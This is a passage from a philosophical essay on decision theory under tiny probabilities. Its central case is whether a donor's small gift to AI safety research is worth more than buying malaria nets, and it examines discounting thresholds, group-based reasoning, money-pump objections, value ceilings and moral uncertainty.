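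Someone could still think AI safety resembles Pascal's mugging if they had almost no confidence in the conditions that all the research depends on. If the chance that any research could prevent an AI catastrophe were 1 in 10 million, adding researchers could never raise it to 1 in a million. But few people who take the danger seriously are so sure that research can't help.

Some contributions to the field overlap much more than others. If a hundred donors all support one method that has a 1% chance of working, their combined chance is at most 1%. It may be higher if they spread the money across several methods that could succeed for different reasons. A donor choosing what to fund should therefore ask whether her project could succeed even if the rest of the field fails.

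### Reasons to act as part of a group

Anyone who appeals to the group's good chance of success must still explain why it gives each member a reason to act. Kosonen considers several justifications without committing to one.

The philosopher Alexander Dietz argues that groups have reasons of their own, for example to benefit people or avoid harming them. On this view, a group may be required to do something even if its members have never coordinated and never will. The operators together have a reason to stop the asteroid, and if a group's reasons carry over to its members, each operator has a reason to do their part. Critics doubt that group reasons carry over in this way. If the other operators refuse, someone who does their part makes the sacrifice and leaves Earth's chance of survival at one in a million.

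The philosopher Julia Nefsky rejects the assumption that an act can help only if it makes a difference. Nefsky (2016) observes in *Featured Philosop-her* that people sometimes see their vote as real progress toward an outcome without thinking that it will change the result, and she thinks they are right. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) gives another example, of consumers whose choices together affect poverty and exploitation in other countries, although no single purchase seems to matter.

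Nefsky doesn't think every causal contribution helps. In Kosonen's summary of her conditions, it must be open whether the outcome will happen, the result must depend partly on whether enough people act, and it must be open whether enough of them will. AI safety seems to meet all three. But Kosonen isn't sure Nefsky would apply the account to the asteroid, where each system has its own small chance of success whatever the others do. Nefsky has said such a case wouldn't be one of collective harm.

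In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that helping gives anyone a reason to act if it makes no difference. The donor also needs to know how strong the reason is, so that she can weigh it against the two people the nets would save. If its strength depends on how much good she should expect her gift to do, she has to multiply the stakes by her small chance after all. If it doesn't, giving $1 might be as good a way of helping as giving $10,000.

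Rule-consequentialists offer another justification, because they think we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule that told every operator to ignore the asteroid would be disastrous, so the operators should follow a better one. Kosonen presumes that a rule in favour of reducing existential risks would also do well. But the best rule probably wouldn't send every donor to AI safety, since returns diminish and some donors should buy nets instead. It might tell people to give until the field has enough money, and then the donor would need to know how much others are giving. A commenter on the EA Forum raised a more basic objection, that one person can't choose which rules everybody else follows. A rule that would work well if everyone accepted it may work badly for someone who follows it alone.

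The last justification comes from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected result, given that one chooses it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. If other people reason as the donor does, her decision to give is evidence that they will give too, even if she has no influence on them. At a 10% baseline risk, about 100 gifts of $10,000 together have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose that 10,000 similar donors are still deciding, and that her decision to give raises her estimate of each one's chance of giving by one percentage point. She should then expect about 100 more gifts, just enough to reach the one-in-a-million threshold.

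Evidential decision theory doesn't help her in this way if her choice is weak evidence of what other donors will choose. She can't count donors who have already decided for their own reasons, or who give to whatever their friends support. The same forum commenter found the theory plausible, but doubted that the donor's choice is evidence about enough people on Earth to matter much.

### Who belongs to the group

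The donor could belong to many groups of different sizes. The table is based on a 10% baseline risk and, as before, the assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of that risk.

| What she counts | Total | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One gift | $10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Her gifts over forty years | $400,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Everyone who funds the same project | $5 million | 1 in 200,000 |
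| Everyone who funds the next $1 billion of work | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

With a threshold of one in a million, her gift is worth nothing if she counts only herself and 80 lives if she counts everyone who funds the same project. With Buffon's threshold, she has to include most of the field for her gift to be worth anything. She can therefore get the answer she wants by choosing a group, much as people can by choosing a threshold.

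*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tentatively suggests that the group should include everyone who takes the same action, perhaps in different amounts. On that view, a $10 gift can count as part of a $1 trillion effort by humanity. A reader asked whether the group should also include the people who are creating the problem. If it included the staff of every AI company, the group could prevent the catastrophe by not building dangerous systems. Its chance of success would then be very high, but the donor would learn nothing from that about what gifts to research can achieve.

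Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, aliens or AI systems would count as members of the group. Under evidential decision theory, others count to the extent that they resemble the person deciding. The group could instead include only people who intend to contribute to a common goal. That fits AI safety donors well, but it leaves out future generations and strangers who face the same kind of choice, even though each-we dilemmas can arise with them too.

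Kosonen imagines asteroids heading for many inhabited planets, each with a single defence system that has a tiny chance of success. If the inhabitants of each planet consider only their own chance and ignore it because it is tiny, nobody uses the systems and everyone dies. If a million planets had used them, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of saving at least one planet would have been 63%.

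Counting the other planets avoids the dilemma, but it has the strange consequence that a person on Earth who operates the only defence system in the universe should do nothing, yet should try if astronomers discover a million distant planets with the same problem. Nothing about Earth has changed, and the operator can't affect the other planets, so this violates separability, the principle that what we should do here doesn't depend on what happens in places we can't influence. Kosonen describes a trade-off in which including more people prevents more dilemmas but makes our choices depend on more strangers. With a large enough group, we might never ignore a small chance.

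We also rarely know what choices other people face. Someone might think there is a tiny probability that countless others face similar choices, and wonder whether to ignore that possibility. If she ignores it, the group is small and she seems right to ignore it, but if she counts it, the group is large and she seems right to count it, so the principle supports whichever choice she makes. AI safety donors have an easier task because they can at least estimate what the field spends, but they still have to decide whether to count everyone who could give or only the people who will.

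### When others will act anyway

A large group can be very likely to succeed because it already has enough members. In the asteroid story, each operator's attempt matters less as more people join.

| Other operators who try | Chance that they stop the asteroid | Chance that one more attempt decides the result | Expected lives saved by that attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
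| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 2.7 million | 2,900 |
| 5 million | 99.3% | 1 in 148 million | 54 |
| 20 million | 99.9999998% | 1 in 485 trillion | 0.00002 |

If each operator considered only the group's chance, the last row would give the strongest reason to join, even though one more attempt there would achieve almost nothing. It makes more sense for each operator to use the group's chance to decide whether her own counts, and then use her own to calculate what her attempt is worth. An operator who joins 5 million others should try if doing so means losing fewer than 54 lives. With 20 million others, she should probably do something else. Nefsky's conditions lead to a similar result, because with 20 million operators it is no longer an open question whether enough people will act.

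AI safety probably doesn't fit the last row, because the field as a whole is not nearly certain to succeed. Its donor may still be replaceable if a large foundation would have funded the same project. But another contribution could reduce a 10% risk of catastrophe that remains after everyone else has done their work. The 80 lives she expects to save come from that remaining risk, so they exclude what others would have done anyway.

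The forum commenter who objected to following rules that others ignore also rejects this use of the group's chance. The commenter argues that someone who cares only about people's welfare should compare the possible results of her own options, and that the group's chance isn't part of those results unless she can influence what the group does. On this view, having a million colleagues gives the operator no reason to count a chance she would ignore if she worked alone.

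### Ignoring small differences in probability

The same commenter proposes applying the threshold to differences in probability. The donor would work out how likely each level of total welfare is under each option, then ignore any difference between the options that is below the threshold. Her gift lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, so with a threshold of 1 in a million she would ignore the change.

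This rule often agrees with state discounting, but the two can differ when a gift might do harm. In the earlier example, a gift had 7 chances in 100 million of preventing a catastrophe and 6 in 100 million of causing one. With a threshold of 5 in 100 million, someone who uses state discounting counts both chances and concludes that the gift saves 80 lives in expectation. Someone who looks only at the difference sees a net reduction of 1 in 100 million and ignores it.

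The proposal leaves the group's chance out of the decision, but it doesn't prevent each-we dilemmas. Each asteroid operator changes the probability of survival by at most one in a million, so each still does nothing. Comparing options two at a time can also produce a circular ranking, as it does under state discounting.

The commenter doesn't think it matters much that people would do badly if everyone followed the rule, since nobody can make everyone follow it. Even so, the commenter finds longtermism fairly plausible, because the universe may be large enough to contain vast numbers of people whose decisions resemble ours. Under evidential decision theory, a donor's choice would then be evidence about what all of them do. Most would be trying to prevent catastrophes on their own planets, as in Kosonen's second asteroid story, so the chance that at least one planet is saved, not necessarily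 ours, would pass the threshold.

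## Deciding whether to use a threshold at all

People who ignore small chances may choose an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better, or may together let an asteroid hit Earth. A donor can avoid both results by dropping the threshold and maximising expected value, but then she has to give her wallet to Pascal's mugger. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value risky options has a serious drawback of this kind.

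### Ten times as many lives, slightly less likely

In their paper, the devil offers extra years of life, but the problem is the same if he offers to save lives. Suppose the donor can save one person for certain. Someone offers her a 0.999 chance of saving ten people instead, then a 0.999<sup>2</sup> chance of saving 100, and so on. Each trade multiplies the number of people by ten and makes success only 0.1% less likely. After *n* trades the chance of saving anyone is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, so we can work out when it falls below each threshold.

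| Threshold | Trade that takes the chance below it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 9,206th |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 11,877th |
| 1 in a million | 13,809th |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 35,215th |

Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond. The donor can accept every trade, which they call being reckless and which is almost the same as fanaticism. She can be timid and refuse some trade that barely lowers her chance of success, however large the new prize is. Or she can say that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first. She then gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

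Beckstead and Thomas leave the third response largely to other philosophers. One drawback is that someone who prefers the first ticket to the last would pay to have it back, and could then make the same trades again. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends transitivity with arguments of this type, in which a person's preferences lead to a sure loss.

A donor who ignores her own chance when it is below a threshold is timid. With a threshold of one in a million, she accepts 13,808 trades before refusing one, and by then she has exchanged a certain rescue for a chance of just over one in a million. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a gamble barely above the threshold is almost as objectionable as one barely below it, so a threshold still allows some of the long shots that people wanted it to rule out.

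### A chance just below the threshold

Suppose a researcher uses state discounting with a threshold of one in a million, and a career in AI safety would give her a 1 in 1.01 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The career would save about 7,900 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. Another job has a 1 in 990,000 chance of saving one person and would otherwise achieve nothing. Under this rule, she should take the other job because only its chance is above the threshold. This would still be true if the AI safety career could save a trillion times as many people.

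Donations have the same problem. With a 10% baseline risk and the conservative model, a gift of $1 million has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who ignores any smaller chance and has already committed $990,000 calculates that her gift is worth nothing so far, and that another $10,000 would make it worth 8,000 lives. The extra $10,000 actually saves only 80 lives in expectation. If another charity could use it to save 1,000 people for certain, she would wrongly refuse to give it to them.

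She could soften the jump by giving less weight to chances just above the threshold, as baseline tail discounting does. But Kosonen notes that a larger prize can make up for this, so a dealer could still charge a large sum for a tiny increase in probability.

Beckstead and Thomas give another example that is a problem even for tail discounting. One machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved machine has the same chance of working, but when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the other 1%. The improved machine is obviously better. Now suppose we ignore the best and worst 9.95% of each machine's results, an unrealistically high threshold. That leaves a 0.05% chance of saving 1,000 people with the first machine and a 0.05% chance of saving 999 with the second, so we choose the worse machine.

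### Paying for what was already free

A threshold can also make someone disagree with her own later choices. Suppose a company founder has a 5% chance of becoming rich enough to give away $10 million. The money could save 2,000 people if she spent it on bed nets. If she spent it on AI safety, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, assuming a 10% baseline risk. Her threshold is one in a million, and she applies it to her own chance of making a difference.

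| Where the $10 million would go | Value to her now | Value to her if she becomes rich |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 5% chance of saving 2,000 people, or 100 lives | 2,000 lives |
| AI safety | 1 in 2 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, or 0 | 80,000 lives |

Today she wants the money to go to nets, but she knows that if she becomes rich she will prefer AI safety. So she pays a lawyer $5,000 to draw up a contract that commits her to nets. She could have had the same result for free by waiting and then giving to nets.

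Kosonen uses a case with this structure, the Independence Money Pump, against every version of discounting she considers. Independence is the principle that if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided the outcome if you don't win is the same. The founder violates it because she prefers funding AI safety to funding nets when she has the money, but prefers a 5% chance of funding nets to a 5% chance of funding AI safety. Someone who maximises expected value prefers AI safety both times, so she doesn't need the lawyer.

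A defender might tell the founder to be resolute, which means making a plan and keeping to it. She would plan to buy nets, skip the contract, and still buy nets if the money arrived, even though she would by then value the other gift forty times as highly. That may be tolerable, but Kosonen describes a much worse case. Suppose someone with a 2% threshold has a 4% chance of facing a choice between nothing and a gamble. The gamble has a 49% chance of a terrible result and a 51% chance of a trivial gain. If the choice never arises, she gets the trivial gain anyway.

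Beforehand, the disaster has a probability of 4% × 49% = 1.96%, so she ignores it and plans to take the gamble. If she is resolute, she later follows that plan and accepts a 49% chance of disaster for almost nothing, however terrible the disaster is. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends this.

Under self-regulation, the founder instead looks ahead at each step to what she will want later, and avoids any choice that would lead to a plan she would reject if she could choose among all the plans now. She would most like to buy nets without a contract. But if she refuses the contract, she will end up giving to AI safety, and if she signs it, she will have wasted $5,000. She would reject both plans, so she can't use self-regulation to decide.

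The founder could object that the free plan was never open to her, since she would not have carried it out. Kosonen replies that this counts against the founder's preferences, because someone with different preferences could have carried out the plan. Kosonen (2024, *Probability discounting and money pumps*) concludes that the argument undermines the plausibility of discounting, and that much of it applies to other theories that violate Independence.

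It's unclear how much weight a donor should give to this. She is unlikely to meet a lawyer who knows her threshold and exploits it, and *Money-Pump Arguments* lists the common objection that such arguments prove too much. Kosonen also mentions that people who maximise expected utility may lose out in some infinite series of trades. But the founder's conflict with her later self doesn't depend on anyone exploiting her. Many people decide on a cause before they know whether they will have money or find a job, and a threshold can make the right cause depend on when they ask.

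### Lotteries with no likely outcomes

Another objection starts from the dartboard problem, where every outcome is so improbable that naive discounting ignores them all. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that discounters therefore need a procedure for deciding which small chances to keep. According to Cibinel, such a procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of ordinary expected value theory or to circular preferences.

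The first problem might arise under a simple procedure that keeps every outcome if all of them are below the threshold. Suppose ten million lottery tickets each carry a slightly different prize of about $10, and a mugger replaces one prize with an astronomical one. Every outcome is still improbable, so we have to keep the astronomical prize, and it dominates the value of the lottery. If we ignored a mugger's promise, he could get us to count it by adding millions of worthless variations to his offer.

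The circular ranking of the three AI safety and malaria projects illustrates the second problem. Tail discounting avoids both the dartboard problem and circular rankings, but it doesn't entirely avoid fanatical verdicts either. It can still imply that Pascal should pay the mugger if he thinks he has a decent chance of going to heaven.

### The case for ignoring small chances

Monton warns that people who maximise expected value will probably end up poor. His warning is persuasive because nothing limits how many long shots they have to accept. Kosonen gives an extreme example in which Satan visits Earth every fifty years and offers to flip a coin. If it lands heads, he will create a vast number of happy planets, but if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly until his next visit. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly not land heads even once in 20 million visits,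 but Satan makes the prize large enough to outweigh this. Someone who maximises expected value accepts every time, and humanity suffers for a billion years.

The AI safety donor's losses are real too, though much smaller. If she gives $10,000 a year for forty years instead of buying nets, about 80 people die whom she could have saved. With a 10% baseline risk, she has a 1 in 2.5 million chance of having prevented a catastrophe. Under expected value theory, this is a good trade, but she will almost certainly never see any benefit from it.

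Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness has theoretical problems as well. If prizes keep their full value however large they grow, a reckless person values the St. Petersburg game above every prize it can offer. Whatever she wins, she would rather trade it for another game, even though she knows she would want to trade those winnings too.

She also prefers any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for infinite value anyway. If they are reckless, they will probably keep looking forever.

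A reckless donor would probably still want to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a civilisation that survives is in the best position to find infinite value if it exists. But that remote possibility would be her main reason, and the deaths of 8 billion people would hardly matter by comparison.

Some objections to discounting don't apply to a weaker form, allowed by Smith's definition, in which people may ignore negligible risks but don't have to. Under this form, the founder can avoid her mistake by counting her 1 in 2 million chance today and leaving the money free for AI safety. But she may also ignore that chance, so she needs a further reason to choose between the two options.

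### A range instead of a single threshold

Keven Bisson, a doctoral student in philosophy at McGill University, defends a more flexible form of discounting in *In Defense of Timidity*. Bisson replaces tail discounting's fixed threshold with a range, within which the threshold depends on context. In one example, the usual threshold is 1 in a trillion and the range runs from 1 in a billion to 1 in a quadrillion. We always count chances above the range and ignore chances below it, except to break ties. Within the range, we may move the threshold, for instance when an option whose chances are just below 1 in a trillion has a far higher expected value than its rival.

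This deals well with the near misses that Beckstead and Thomas describe, since we would no longer reject an enormous prize because its chance was a hair below the threshold. But the bottom of the range is itself a sharp line. Consider three options:

- Save one person for certain.
- Take a 1 in 500 trillion chance of saving 10<sup>18</sup> people, worth 2,000 lives in expectation.
- Take a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of saving 10<sup>20</sup> people, worth 50,000 lives in expectation.

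If we compare the options two at a time, the second beats the first, because its chance is within the range and we may lower the threshold to include it. The third beats the second, because both are below the usual threshold and we break the tie by expected value. But the first beats the third, because the third's chance is below the whole range. Our preferences are again circular, which is one side of Cibinel's dilemma.

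Bisson concludes that individuals may help people alive today instead of prioritizing the far future, although societies may have a duty to protect it. According to the abstract for McGill's *Work-in-Progress Session* (2024), where Bisson presented the paper, only societies could have such a duty. The conclusion depends on the assumption that one person's chance of making a difference is below the threshold. To support this, Bisson cites Kosonen's figure of a 1 in 125 trillion chance that $4,000 prevents extinction in a pandemic.

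For AI safety, by contrast, the conservative model gives $4,000 a 1 in 25 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe if the baseline risk is 0.1%, and a 1 in 250 million chance if it is 10%. The first chance is within Bisson's illustrative range but above the usual threshold. The second is above the whole range, so under Bisson's rules we would count it in every context. Bisson's numbers are only an example, but someone who wants to excuse individuals from AI safety still needs to argue for a threshold much higher than 1 in a trillion.

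Bisson's main objection to recklessness is that expected value is a good guide only when a gamble is repeated often enough for the wins and losses to average out. With a 1 in 125 trillion chance of success, that could mean sacrificing trillions of lives before the first success. The objection has some force against the small donor, but it also threatens the distinction between individuals and societies. Humanity can go extinct only once, so a country whose programme has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing extinction can't count on wins and losses averaging out either. Bisson would presumably say that 1 in 100 is large enough to act on without repetition. In that case the deciding factor is the size of the chance, so we still have to choose a threshold.

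### Putting a ceiling on value

Someone who accepts an upper limit on value can resist Pascal's mugging without ignoring any probability, because beyond some point extra happy days add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas show that among people who go by expected value, the timid are exactly those who accept such a limit.

A ceiling affects small contributions very differently from a threshold. Suppose the donor decides that no act, however many people it saves, can be worth more than some fixed number of lives. At a 10% baseline risk, her gift has a 1 in 100 million chance of success and the nets save two people. The gift is better if the ceiling is above

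2 × 100 million = 200 million lives.

For the donor with $10 million, the chance is a thousand times larger, but the nets would also save a thousand times as many people, so she needs the same ceiling of 200 million. A threshold of one in a million excludes the small gift and keeps the large one, while a ceiling has the same effect on both as long as impact is proportional to spending. A donor can therefore reject the mugging and still give to AI safety if she thinks saving everyone alive is worth at least a fortieth as much as saving 8 billion people separately.

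The ceiling could instead apply to the value of the world as a whole. Suppose a world with *N* people has a value of 1 − e<sup>−*N*/10 billion</sup>, which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. With 8 billion people alive, the value is 0.55, and each extra person adds a little less than the one before. If we count a life as the value one more person would add, losing everyone would be as bad as losing about 12 billion lives, and the gift would be worth about 123 lives instead of 80. This kind of ceiling weakens arguments that rely on trillions of future people, but it can strengthen the case for protecting people alive today.

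A ceiling on value also has some unpleasant results. Beckstead and Thomas ask us to suppose that 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life are almost as good as any life can be. One coin-flip bet gives 10<sup>10</sup> happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another gives 10<sup>80</sup> happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The extra second of misery can then outweigh all the extra happy years.

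Ceilings can even encourage people to bet on remote possibilities. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records showing that their ancestors also lived well. They can either slightly help everyone alive or do something that helps only a few people, and only if a conspiracy faked the records. If the records are true, the world is already near the ceiling and helping everyone adds almost nothing, so they may choose the second option. According to the abstract of Kosonen's thesis, theories that have a ceiling and measure the good by adding up people's welfare can also recommend options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

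### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) instead uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. On this view, the donor should reject any dominated option but may choose freely among the rest.

If we consider only what the donor's money does, neither option dominates. The nets are far more likely to save at least two lives, and the gift is more likely to save at least three. But she is also uncertain about how much good the rest of the world contains, which may change whether one option dominates. We then have to compare how likely each option is to bring the total good up to any given level. The nets do so if the total would otherwise fall short by no more than two lives, while the gift does so if the shortfall is no more than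 8 billion lives and the gift prevents the catastrophe.

If she is very uncertain about the total, it will rarely fall short by as little as two lives. Suppose her probabilities fall away exponentially on both sides of her best guess, so that whenever the world falls short of some low level, it does so by an average of *s* lives. The chance that it falls short by no more than two is then about 2/*s*. The gift succeeds with probability *p* and is almost always large enough to make up the difference, so it dominates the nets if

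*p* ≥ 2/*s*, or *s* ≥ 2/*p*.

For the $10,000 gift at a 10% risk, *s* has to be at least 200 million lives, assuming that the rest of the world's value is independent of whether the gift succeeds. Few people could estimate the total welfare of everyone who will ever live to within 200 million lives, let alone if they included animals or life on other planets. So the donor may be required to prefer the gift to the nets even if they don't accept expected value theory.

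Bostrom's Pascal is asked to give up one happy day for a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of a reward. In the same model, he has to pay only if *s* is at least 10 quadrillion happy days, or roughly 400 billion lifetimes. The mugger can't lower this figure by promising more, because it depends on the probability. *Exceeding Expectations* argues more generally that dominance is harder to achieve when an option's advantage depends on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs, so we are often permitted to decline a Pascal's mugging.

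This approach separates the donor from Pascal without choosing a threshold, but it depends on the shape of her uncertainty. If her probabilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), they fall so steeply at the extremes that the nets are more likely to reach some very low levels of total value, and neither option dominates. Someone who expects the universe to contain trillions of other beings might also be uncertain enough to have to pay the mugger. What the donor ought to do on Earth also depends on how much she knows about distant places, a result that Beckstead and Thomas count against timid theories.

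### When the donor is unsure which rule is right

After all this, the donor may have no settled view. Suppose she is 50% confident in expected value theory and 50% confident in state discounting with a threshold of one in a million. She might average what her gift is worth under each:

50% × 80 lives + 50% × 0 lives = 40 lives.

The nets are worth two lives whether or not she discounts tiny probabilities, so she should give to AI safety. She should prefer the nets only if she is more than 97.5% confident in discounting. If the AI safety gift instead has the conservative 1 in 10 billion chance, it is worth at most 0.8 lives, and she should buy nets however confident she is, unless she counts future generations.

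Averaging across theories favours whichever theory assigns the highest stakes. Suppose Pascal is 99.9% confident in discounting. The mugger's offer of 10<sup>18</sup> happy days is worth 100 days if expected value theory is right and nothing if discounting is right, so its average value is 0.1 days and Pascal keeps his wallet. If the mugger then offers a hundred times as many days, the average rises to ten days and Pascal should hand over his wallet.

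Beckstead and Thomas show that this is hard to avoid. They assume that each theory a person finds at all credible ranks simple gambles by expected utility, and that her own preferences do too. They also assume that if every such theory ranks one option at least as high as another, and some theory ranks it higher, she should prefer it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utilities are a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with every weight above zero. If even one theory puts no upper limit on utility, the sum has no upper limit either, and she is reckless. The theorem covers someone unsure whether value is bounded, but it doesn't cover state discounting, which isn't a form of expected utility theory.

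The donor's 40 lives are less troubling than Pascal's ten days if she counts only people alive today, because nobody can raise the stakes above 8 billion. But suppose she also gives 1% credence to a view on which preventing a catastrophe saves 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Even with a 1 in 10 billion chance of success, that view alone adds

1% × 10<sup>16</sup> ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> = 10,000 lives

to the average, and almost nothing else she believes will affect her choice.

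She could instead follow the theory she is most confident in, as the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have proposed. A small credence in recklessness would then have no effect. But if some argument lowered her confidence in discounting from 51% to 49%, she would switch from buying nets to giving to AI safety, although she had barely changed her mind. Other philosophers deny that there are any interesting rules for acting under this kind of uncertainty. If they are right, being unsure gives her no reason to average across the theories, and what she should do depends on which theory is true.
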